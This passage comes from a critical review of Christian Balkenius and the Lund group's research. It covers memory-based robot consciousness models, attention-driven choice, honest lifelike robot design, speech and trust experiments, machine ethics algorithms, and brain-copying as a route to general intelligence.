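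Changing a single setting thus made the same network produce either the infant's error or the older child's correct answer. The result is neat but not surprising. Long-term memory favoured the place shown most often and working memory favoured the latest, so the answer had to depend on the strength of working memory. The simulation shows that weak working memory is enough to cause the error, but not that it is the cause in infants. Adele Diamond has proposed that infants repeat a reaching movement that previously brought them the toy. Balkenius and colleagues do not exclude this, and their simulation could not test it, because the system only reports a place and does not reach for it.

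### The other simulations

The test of perception was pattern completion. The network learned three shapes, an L, an X and a plus sign, and completed the L when given part of it. The paper compares this with the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which people see the undrawn edges of a white triangle. The comparison is loose, since the network restored a shape it had stored, whereas people see the triangle's edges even the first time they look. An earlier and more complex Lund model by Jens Månsson did fill in the contours.

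To test object permanence, the modellers showed the system three objects in three places. It could then recall the place when given the object, and the object when given the place. When given only the features that objects X and Y shared, it recalled Y, which it had been shown more recently.

In a delayed matching to sample task, an animal sees a stimulus, waits, and then has to pick out the same stimulus from several. The system saw X and, after a delay, either X or Y. The second X produced no surprise signal, but Y did. The modellers left the choice to some other mechanism, which they assumed would pick the less surprising stimulus.

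Two simulations let the memory run without input. In one, memories X and Y shared features, as did Y and Z, but X and Z shared none. At low noise, the system moved between X and Y and between Y and Z, but never directly between X and Z. At higher noise, it also moved directly between X and Z. In a further run, it kept returning to the same memory. The explanation in the text is the absence of noise, but the explanation in the figure caption is weak synaptic depression. In the other simulation, the system had learned the sequences X, Y, Z and P, Q, R. Given X or P, it replayed the sequence that began with that memory. With more noise, it sometimes jumped from Z to Q and produced X, Y, Z, Q, R, an episode it had never experienced.

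Balkenius and colleagues liken this to daydreaming. They think the wandering has no function and follows from how the memory works, but that the new combinations can be useful in making plans. They acknowledge that the system can only wander among states it has already experienced.

The last simulation concerned vicarious trial and error, or trying options in imagination before acting. Rats at a fork in a maze look back and forth before they choose. The system had learned two routes, one through A, B and C to a dead end, and one through X, Y and Z to the goal. It replayed A, B, C when cued with the view to the left, and X, Y, Z and the goal when cued with the view to the right. The model had no decision mechanism, but one could use these replays to pick the right-hand path. The maze had only two learned routes and one decision, so the result supports little more than what the paper calls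 "elementary planning operations".

The simulations also share the weakness that the modellers set the noise, gains and similar values by hand so that the model would "show the desired properties in each case". They therefore don't meet the standard the group later set in *System-level brain modeling*, that one set of parameters should fit all the data. Real brains change their gain from task to task, so it is reasonable for the settings to differ, but a mechanism inside the model should set them. Balkenius and colleagues suggested that a complete robot could learn them by reinforcement. They contrast their system, which learned its sequences from observation, with one by Jared Sylvester and James Reggia, who explicitly programmed the control of working memory. But the Lund system also had less control to learn, because it stored every state automatically.

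### The claim to consciousness

The paper concludes that the robot would be conscious, "at least to the extent that it can be tested in behavioral experiments". However, no robot took the tests. A robot already had minimal versions of the camera and location inputs, but its senses needed more work before it could repeat the simulated experiments in a natural environment.

Even if a robot passed every test, the argument that it was conscious would have a gap. Balkenius and colleagues call an inner world a *sine qua non* of consciousness, meaning that nothing can be conscious without one, but this doesn't imply that everything with an inner world is conscious. They try to close the gap by proposing that consciousness is nothing extra and occurs naturally once a memory can fill in sensory information and move from state to state. The simulations don't test this proposal, because their results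 would have been the same if it were false.

The two tests are also poor criteria for an inner world. A short program that lists the last known place of every object would pass both, while a nine-month-old who looks under box A fails one of them. If the tests are minimal criteria, that infant has no inner world and so is not conscious, which hardly anyone would accept. The paper counts sensations as conscious, and infants clearly have sensations. The tests make more sense as measures of how far an inner world has developed.

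Balkenius and colleagues could reply that the short program doesn't fill in perceptions or daydream, while their model does both with mechanisms resembling the brain's. This is reasonable, but they would no longer be using behaviour as the criterion, and would need to explain why these particular mechanisms produce consciousness.

Peter Hankins raised several objections to the model in *Robot Memory*, a post on the consciousness blog Conscious Entities. The most important concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee. The 2018 paper equates qualia with sensations. Hankins answers that sensations, as people usually understand the word, are physical events that anyone can investigate, while qualia are not. He holds that a philosopher's "zombie twin", physically identical to a person but with no inner experience, would have sensations but no qualia. On this view,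 the model does not address the "Hard Problem", the question of why any physical process comes with experience.

The paper equates sensations with qualia without arguing for it. Its best defence is its qualification, since behavioural experiments could not tell the twin from the person either, but this only limits the claim to what behaviour can show and does not justify the equation. Hankins does not think this ruins the project. If sceptics about qualia are right, nothing further needs explaining, and if they are wrong, an account of the physical side of thinking would still be a major achievement.

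Hankins's other objections are smaller:

- The line between sensation and perception is fuzzy, and perhaps no conscious sensation is free of interpretation. This matters little to the model, which starts at the top of the sensory hierarchy and contains only the perceptions.
- "Imagination" covers too much, from picturing an absent object to planning. The simulations partly answer this, since replay, recombination and looking ahead use the same mechanisms under different conditions.
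- The paper treats emotion as an early content of consciousness, yet makes the inner world, which excludes emotion, essential to it. Nothing in the paper resolves this.
- New ideas may be more than recombinations of old ones. Here the paper concedes the limit for its own daydreams.

Hankins nevertheless liked the overall direction, especially the decision to imitate human memory instead of using a computer's perfect recall.

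In *Consciousness in Humanoid Robots*, Chella, Cangelosi and colleagues (2019), who edited the collection in which the Lund paper appeared, distinguish consciousness as experience from consciousness as function. They count having an inner model of the world and anticipating perceptions among the functions, which gives the Lund model a fair claim to part of functional consciousness. *Symbolic Modeling of Asynchronous Neural Dynamics Reveals Potential Synchronous Roots*, a 2019 paper by other researchers, goes further and describes "a prototypal form of consciousness" as arising in the model. In the same collection as the Lund paper, Riccardo Manzotti and Antonio Chella reject the usual approaches to robot consciousness, including those based on cognitive mechanisms. They consider it a fallacy to place an intermediate level, such as information processing, between the physical world and experience.

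Prescott and Dominey (2024), in *Synthesizing the temporal self*, review robot models of episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. Following the psychologist Endel Tulving, they hold that a memory is fully episodic only if it relates to a self that persists in time. Many animals can remember what happened, where and when, which researchers call "episodic-like" memory. The Lund system replays what and where in the right order but contains no representation of itself, so its memory would be episodic-like at most. Balkenius and colleagues define remembering as having an image that one judges to match a real event, yet they describe no component that makes this judgement. When the system produces X, Y, Z, Q, R, nothing marks the sequence as invented. Prescott and Dominey leave open whether any machine could have fully episodic memory.

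### Arousal and choice

Two follow-up papers added parts that the 2018 model lacked. In one of them, *Arousal and awareness in a humanoid robot*, Balkenius, Tjøstheim and Johansson (2018) describe an arousal system that could take over a setting the modellers had adjusted by hand. An internal day-and-night clock and novel or emotionally charged stimuli control the robot's arousal, which gives emotion a role that the memory paper had set aside. Arousal determines the robot's level of awareness, and the researchers treat different levels as different states of consciousness. During a task, arousal also adjusts how random the robot's decisions are, and so whether it explores or exploits what it already knows. Calling the levels "awareness" raises the same difficulty as before, because a robot can have a sleep cycle and a variable level of alertness whether or not it experiences anything.

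In standard reinforcement learning, a system learns the value of each action by passing reward backward from the goal over many attempts. In the 2020 paper, Balkenius and colleagues argue that people often choose differently, by imagining a future in which they have made the choice and evaluating that future. A shopper comparing two packets of pasta may recall a good dinner, or be reminded of a summer beach by shell-shaped pasta, and the packets get their value only from these memories.

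In the model, attention moves between the objects, and each one sets off a chain of memories. A value system scores every memory, and an accumulator for the attended object adds up the scores. The first accumulator to reach a threshold wins:

dxᵢ/dt = −λxᵢ + αIᵢ + β Σ Iⱼ + γf(xᵢ) + δ Σ f(xⱼ) + noise

xᵢ is the total for object i, and the sums run over the other objects. Iᵢ is the incoming value, which is zero unless the object has attention, and λ makes the total leak away. α and γ set the excitation from new input and from the total itself. β and δ set the inhibition from the competing objects.

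The simulations reproduced several familiar features of human choice. When the two objects had values of 0.4 and 0.6, the model almost always chose the better one at low noise, and chose faster but less accurately as noise rose. Stronger inhibition from incoming value made it slower and more accurate. Like people, it also took longer to choose between options of similar value, but only because the two values had to add up to 1, so the better option's value fell as the two converged. When the modellers kept the better option at 1 and raised the other, decisions became faster.

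The model also combines the two possible explanations of the 2015 eye-gaze experiment. An object gains value only while it has attention, and the leading object can attract more attention. Strengthening the second effect sped up decisions but hardly changed which object was chosen.

The model discounted future rewards, which the modellers had not expected. Reinforcement learning usually includes a discount factor, a number that makes distant rewards count for less, but this model has none. *The Missing Link Between Memory and Reinforcement Learning* reports a choice between two rewards of 1, one available at once and the other after zero to nine memory steps. The delayed reward was chosen less often as the chain grew longer, because a long chain delivers value to its accumulator less often and is more likely to be interrupted by a shift of attention. An immediate reward of 0.9 was as attractive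 as a reward of 1 two steps away. A conventional discount factor would have to be about 0.95 per step to give the same balance, since 0.95 squared is roughly 0.9.

This explanation implies that when two options are equally valuable, people should prefer the one whose value they reach after recalling fewer details. Balkenius and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

The 2020 model still left out much of what a robot would need. The modellers set all the associations beforehand, so the model learned nothing during the simulations. They also merged the "what" and "where" networks into one. Instead of fitting the parameters to human data, they tested whether a single consistent set could reproduce the experimental results. The Lund group had also wanted its memory model to explain priming, in which one stimulus eases the processing of a later one, according to Lund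 University Cognitive Science's *Integrated Models of Memory* (2018). The 2020 paper mentions priming only as a possible extension.

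## Views on lifelike robots, machine ethics and human-level AI

In *Almost Alive*, Balkenius and Johansson (2022) argue that designers should not try to make a robot pass for a human. People react instinctively to lifelike movement even when they know that a machine is producing it, so designers can use such movement to help people understand a robot without pretending that it is alive. Balkenius had used the same title in Swedish, *Nästan levande*, for a popular-science chapter in 2017.

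### Imitation and deception

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a person converses by text with a hidden partner and then judges whether it is a human or a machine. If the person can't tell, the machine counts as intelligent. Balkenius and Johansson think the test's one major drawback is that people are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA (1966) imitated a therapist who leaves most of the talking to the client. If the user mentioned a parent, ELIZA could reply with a stock request to hear more about the family. Some participants asked to be left alone with it to discuss their problems. Kenneth Colby's PARRY imitated a person with paranoid schizophrenia, which made its strange replies plausible. A conversation between the two programs soon became empty, because both relied on a human to supply the content.

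Balkenius and Johansson wrote in 2022 that even experts found it hard to identify the best programs within a few minutes, but that a longer conversation easily exposed them. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested newer systems in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular kind of person, judges chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual human. It did much worse without those instructions. The experiment doesn't show what happens in longer conversations. However, ELIZA was recognizable as a machine because it had nothing to contribute, and current models can discuss almost any subject at length.

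Other researchers have tried to imitate the human body. Hiroshi Ishiguro has built the android Repliee Q2 and a remote-controlled copy of himself. At a robot exhibition in Osaka, either Balkenius or Johansson mistook Repliee Q2 for a person giving a talk, until noticing the odd position of an arm. The two see a case for such work, since copying more aspects of a human brings researchers closer to an artificial human. They quote the cyberneticians Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, who wrote that "the best model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat". But small faults in a nearly perfect copy disturb people, an effect known as the uncanny valley, although later studies have questioned how general it is. People also notice when a robot repeats exactly the same movement or phrase.

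Rodney Brooks's robots gave an impression of life in a different way. One of them, Herbert, collected empty cans in the laboratory and threw them away. It looked for the bin when someone handed it a can, and for another can when someone took that one away. It had no plan or model of the world, and looked nothing like a person. Brooks's later humanoid, Cog, never reached the self-awareness originally planned for 1997, but its gaze made even the researchers who had programmed its vision uncomfortable, and they put up screens so that they could work.

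### Honest design

Balkenius and Johansson conclude that a robot should copy the details of human movement and gaze but not human appearance. When two people meet in a corridor, each can usually tell from the other's movements whether the other has noticed them and will step aside. A robot that gave the same signals would be easier to work with, even if its job was not social. Their robot Epi is an attempt at such a design.

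Their main evidence is a 2020 experiment by Ingar Brinck, Balkenius and others, in which people stacked boxes with a robot that moved either as efficiently as possible or in a more communicative, social way. People who worked with the communicative robot unconsciously returned its social movements and sought more eye contact with it. The experimenters had changed the movements only slightly, so the result supports the claim that small cues matter, though it doesn't show that they are harmless.

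People can tell from a robot's mechanical appearance what kind of thing they are dealing with, but not how much it understands. Balkenius and Johansson begin by warning that a lifelike robot can seem more intelligent than it is, and a robot with visible joints could too. They also want Epi's pupils to influence people unconsciously, and people can't easily discount an influence they don't notice. The best defence of the pupils is that a model of the brain's pupil control drives them, so their size reflects something in the control system. That defence would not apply if a designer animated them simply to win sympathy.

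Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025) describes a study in which people attributed more of a mind to a humanoid robot when AI-generated pictures showed it with eyes than when they showed it without. A robotic appearance therefore doesn't stop people from attributing a mind to a robot.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of interpreting behaviour, as the result of beliefs and desires, the intentional stance. Balkenius and Johansson discuss it in connection with the film *Ex Machina*, in which a programmer has to judge whether a visibly mechanical robot is really aware. In their account, Dennett and Brooks would say that it doesn't matter whether the robot is really aware, and that it is reasonable to treat a robot as conscious if it appears conscious, just as people assume that others are conscious without being able to prove it.

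Balkenius and Johansson report this view but do not argue for it. Their own case rests only on the psychological claim that people respond to lifelike behaviour whether or not the robot is conscious. That claim creates a difficulty for the view they attribute to Dennett and Brooks. If designers give a robot certain movements because people respond to them, those movements are poor evidence of consciousness. In *Almost Alive* and in his magazine interview, Balkenius takes no position on the welfare of AI systems or on whether language models are conscious.

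### Speech and trust

One of the group's experiments suggests how people might come to trust a plainly mechanical robot without good reason. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022) showed 227 people online videos in which someone presents an object to the robot Epi. The working version turns its head toward the object for about a second and then looks back at the camera, while the faulty version turns its head in a random direction.

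The 110 participants in the first experiment also heard the robot recite facts about the object in a computerised voice. The researchers told them that the robot was meant to answer children's questions in a classroom, and that the study compared voices. The 117 participants in the second experiment saw a silent robot and were told that it was reporting what it saw to an operator. Each participant saw only one version. They rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 100, first from a still picture and again after the video.

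With speech, the researchers found no significant difference in trust between the faulty and the working robot (p = 0.179, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect). Without speech, the faulty robot lost significantly more trust (p < 0.05). The participants also rated the robot's other qualities, with these average scores:

| Robot | Perceived intelligence | Likeability | Animacy |
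|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking, working | 4.14 | 4.01 | 2.90 |
| Speaking, faulty | 3.93 | 3.76 | 2.82 |
| Silent, working | 3.31 | 3.33 | 2.46 |
| Silent, faulty | 3.04 | 2.97 | 2.24 |

Krantz and colleagues conclude that speech almost completely made up for the loss of trust, probably because it made the robot seem more intelligent. If this explanation is right, the working robot should also have gained trust by speaking, because speech raised its perceived intelligence about as much as the faulty robot's. But the researchers found no significant difference in trust between its speaking and silent versions (p = 0.230).

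The comparison is also weaker than it looks. The first experiment was originally about gaze, and the researchers turned to speech only after it gave no clear result. Finding a significant effect in one experiment but not in the other does not establish that the effects differ, and the researchers do not report a direct test of the difference. The participants in the silent experiment were also 12 years older on average, although the two groups had similar attitudes to robots.

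The change of scenario matters more. Looking the wrong way is a serious fault in a robot that has to report what it sees, but much less so in one that answers questions. The speaking robot also gave facts about the right object, so people had a fairly good reason to think it had recognised the object despite its odd gaze. It had not recognised anything, because the researchers had recorded its speech and movements in advance. Krantz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for what the robot said or for the different scenarios, and they planned a follow-up.

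Other members of the group have since studied emotional signals. In *Expressing Robot Emotion Using Eye Colors, Pupil Sizes, Eye Direction*, Tärning, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2025) showed people pictures of Epi and asked how strongly it seemed to express each of six emotions. People strongly associated red eyes with anger, and saw more disgust and sadness when the light was dimmer. Coloured light suits the idea of honest design because it can convey an emotion without copying a human face. But the study measured what people saw, and Epi did not have to be in any corresponding state.

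### The ethics project

Balkenius's WASP-HS project, "Ethical aspects of autonomous AI systems", asked how a robot could behave morally. According to the interview in Lund University's magazine, the project had five years of funding, and its other members were Ylva von Gerber, Frank Zenker, Birger Johansson and two doctoral students. Lund's catalogue lists *Almost Alive* under the project. Balkenius said he tried out ethical theories on robots, such as one based on duty and another based on doing good, to see how they worked in practice. One difficulty he saw with rules is that a robot can interpret them in ways nobody intended.

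He and Jakob Stenseke then studied how long moral decisions take. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), they pointed out that a self-driving car about to crash has little time to reason. They also thought computing demands would be easier to measure than moral quality, since researchers had no common tests for comparing ethical machines.

Earlier results conflicted on how much computation ethical theories require. An analysis from 2005 found that both consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules, can take exponential time in the worst case. Each addition to the problem then multiplies the time needed. A 2020 analysis of action plans found that two kinds of deontology need only linear time, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check. It also found that checking a plan against utilitarianism,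 the best-known form of consequentialism, is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe no fast method can solve such problems in general.

Stenseke and Balkenius took an experimental approach. They simulated ten situations, each with a set of possible actions, and gave every action a random whole number between −40 and +40 as its consequence. The program did not know these values until it had tried the actions. They compared three algorithms:

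- ConsExplore tries every action once. After that, each time the situation comes up, it compares all the known values and chooses the highest.
- ConsExploit repeats the first action it finds with a positive value, and tries a new one only if it knows of none.
- ConsExploreDeo explores in the same way as ConsExplore, but then saves the best action as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y".

For example, a situation might offer four actions worth −10, +5, +30 and +12, in that order. ConsExplore tries all four and chooses +30, but compares the four values again at every later visit. ConsExploit tries the first action, then the second, and keeps choosing +5 from then on. ConsExploreDeo also finds +30, and afterwards only looks up the rule.

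The researchers ran each algorithm for 300 decisions and counted every step as one unit of time. All three began to level off after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but reached only satisfactory values. ConsExploreDeo reached the best values with a twentieth of the computation ConsExplore needed. Stenseke and Balkenius conclude that moral rules can reduce the calculation needed, and compare this with the psychological theory that people make some moral judgements by fast intuition and others by slow deliberation.

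The idea is plausible, but the simulation adds little support for it. A program that saves an answer will always be faster than one that works it out again, whether or not the question is a moral one. The factor of twenty depends on the simulated world, because a rule saves more work when there are more actions to compare. None of the algorithms is purely deontological. A strict deontologist would keep a promise even if breaking it had better results, whereas ConsExploreDeo's rules come entirely from results. These rules would also become outdated if the consequences changed, which never happened in the simulation.

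A larger problem for a real robot is that ConsExplore and ConsExploreDeo have to perform every harmful action once to learn that it is harmful. Stenseke and Balkenius say that such exploration suits only situations where no action is devastating, which excludes the car in their example. They also admit that the time a real car spends on the ethical decision might be trivial compared with the resources its sensors and training require. The simulation leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is expressing the moral value of every outcome as a number, because those numbers are given in advance.

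Stenseke later analysed the same question more theoretically in work that became part of a doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025). In it, Stenseke thanks Balkenius, one of the supervisors, for bringing him into the project. Stenseke argues that designers should develop moral machines from the bottom up, paying close attention to the human practices the machines will take part in. The thesis also discusses problems with building machines on ethical theories, so it differs somewhat from the approach Balkenius had described in the interview.

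### The magazine interview

Lund University's undated article is from late 2019 or early 2020. It mentions the first 16 WASP-HS projects, which WASP-HS announced in *16 projekt inom AI och autonoma system får anslag* (2019), and says the graduate school will recruit its first students "in the spring" to start in autumn 2020.

Balkenius said that researchers often make robots sound more advanced than they are. He blamed this partly on the media and partly on incentives in research. Grant applicants want to show more progress than the last time they applied, and researchers advance their careers by publishing quickly and making their results sound important. He thought research could not serve its purpose unless researchers were honest. By that standard, his group's 2018 claim about a conscious robot was rather bold, because the system had run only in simulation.

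Asked whether robots would take over and become smarter than people, Balkenius answered, "No, no, not in my lifetime in any case." His reasons concerned physical robots, which he said could work in factories, warehouses and large offices without carpets or thresholds but would need much more intelligence to work in a home. He was happy with his own robot lawnmower but not with his robot vacuum cleaner.

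The forecast looks much less safe in December 2026. AI models have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They already outperform most people in these areas, and some forecasters expect them to overtake the best experts in nearly every field within a few years. The forecast covers Balkenius's lifetime, so it could still prove right, and he was answering a question about robots rather than software. His point about homes has held up better, though the difficulty of housework turned out to be a poor guide to how soon machines would do advanced intellectual work. When the company 1X opened orders for its household humanoid NEO in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

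He also said that AI had come so far that nobody could slow it down, and that people should therefore aim for the best possible outcome. A technology's progress does not by itself determine whether governments or companies can slow it. Competition between countries might prevent them from doing so, but that would need a separate argument. His conclusion is sensible even if AI can be slowed.

Balkenius saw a strong future for robots that help old people live in their own homes, but immediately rejected the idea of robots as company for them. The article gives no reason. His view seems compatible with his hope that the ethics project would lead to empathic robots, because the examples he gave were about how close to stand to someone and how to sense the norms of a group. A robot needs these skills to help a person without being a nuisance. *Almost Alive* makes the same distinction throughout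 between understanding people and pretending to be one of them.

### Reproducing the brain

Balkenius later took a more hopeful view of general intelligence, the ability to handle a very wide range of tasks. In *Elements of cognition for general intelligence*, Balkenius, Johansson and Tjøstheim (2023) argue that human cognition is very different from what classical AI assumed, and that this opens a path to intelligent systems that is in many ways "both simpler and more attainable". They think an intelligent system needs many interacting subsystems, coupled to a body and to the environment, rather than a "single silver bullet". They propose to build one by faithfully reproducing known brain processes in a system-level model with many parts.

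The brain is the only system known in 2023 to have produced human-level intelligence, so copying it is appealing. A body can also make some problems easier. The robot Herbert did not need to remember whether it was holding a can, because it could feel it in its hand. But engineers can't tell which of the brain's features matter just from knowing that it works, and a faithful copy may include many that have more to do with evolution than with intelligence.

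Language models count against the strong form of Balkenius's 1995 argument, and they are also strong evidence against the claim that general intelligence requires this approach. Most consist of one kind of layer repeated many times. Nobody designed their parts to match brain regions, and they have no bodies. Yet they write software, prove theorems and converse on almost any subject, while BAM, the Lund group's large brain model, was still unfinished in July 2025.

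Balkenius and colleagues can reply that developers now give language models search engines, external memory and programs that check their work, so a finished AI system has more parts than the model alone. They can also reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so may have acquired the results of physical experience second-hand. Their other replies are that the models need far more text than a child hears, and that household robots still have trouble with things most people find easy.

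These replies support a narrower claim than the one in the 2023 paper. Additional subsystems are useful, but the ones developers have added are ordinary software, not models of the hippocampus or the cerebellum. Copying the brain may still prove a good way to build robots that learn from little experience, and it remains a reasonable way to study the brain. To show that it is also a good route to general intelligence, the group would need a robot that outperforms conventionally trained ones on the same tasks.
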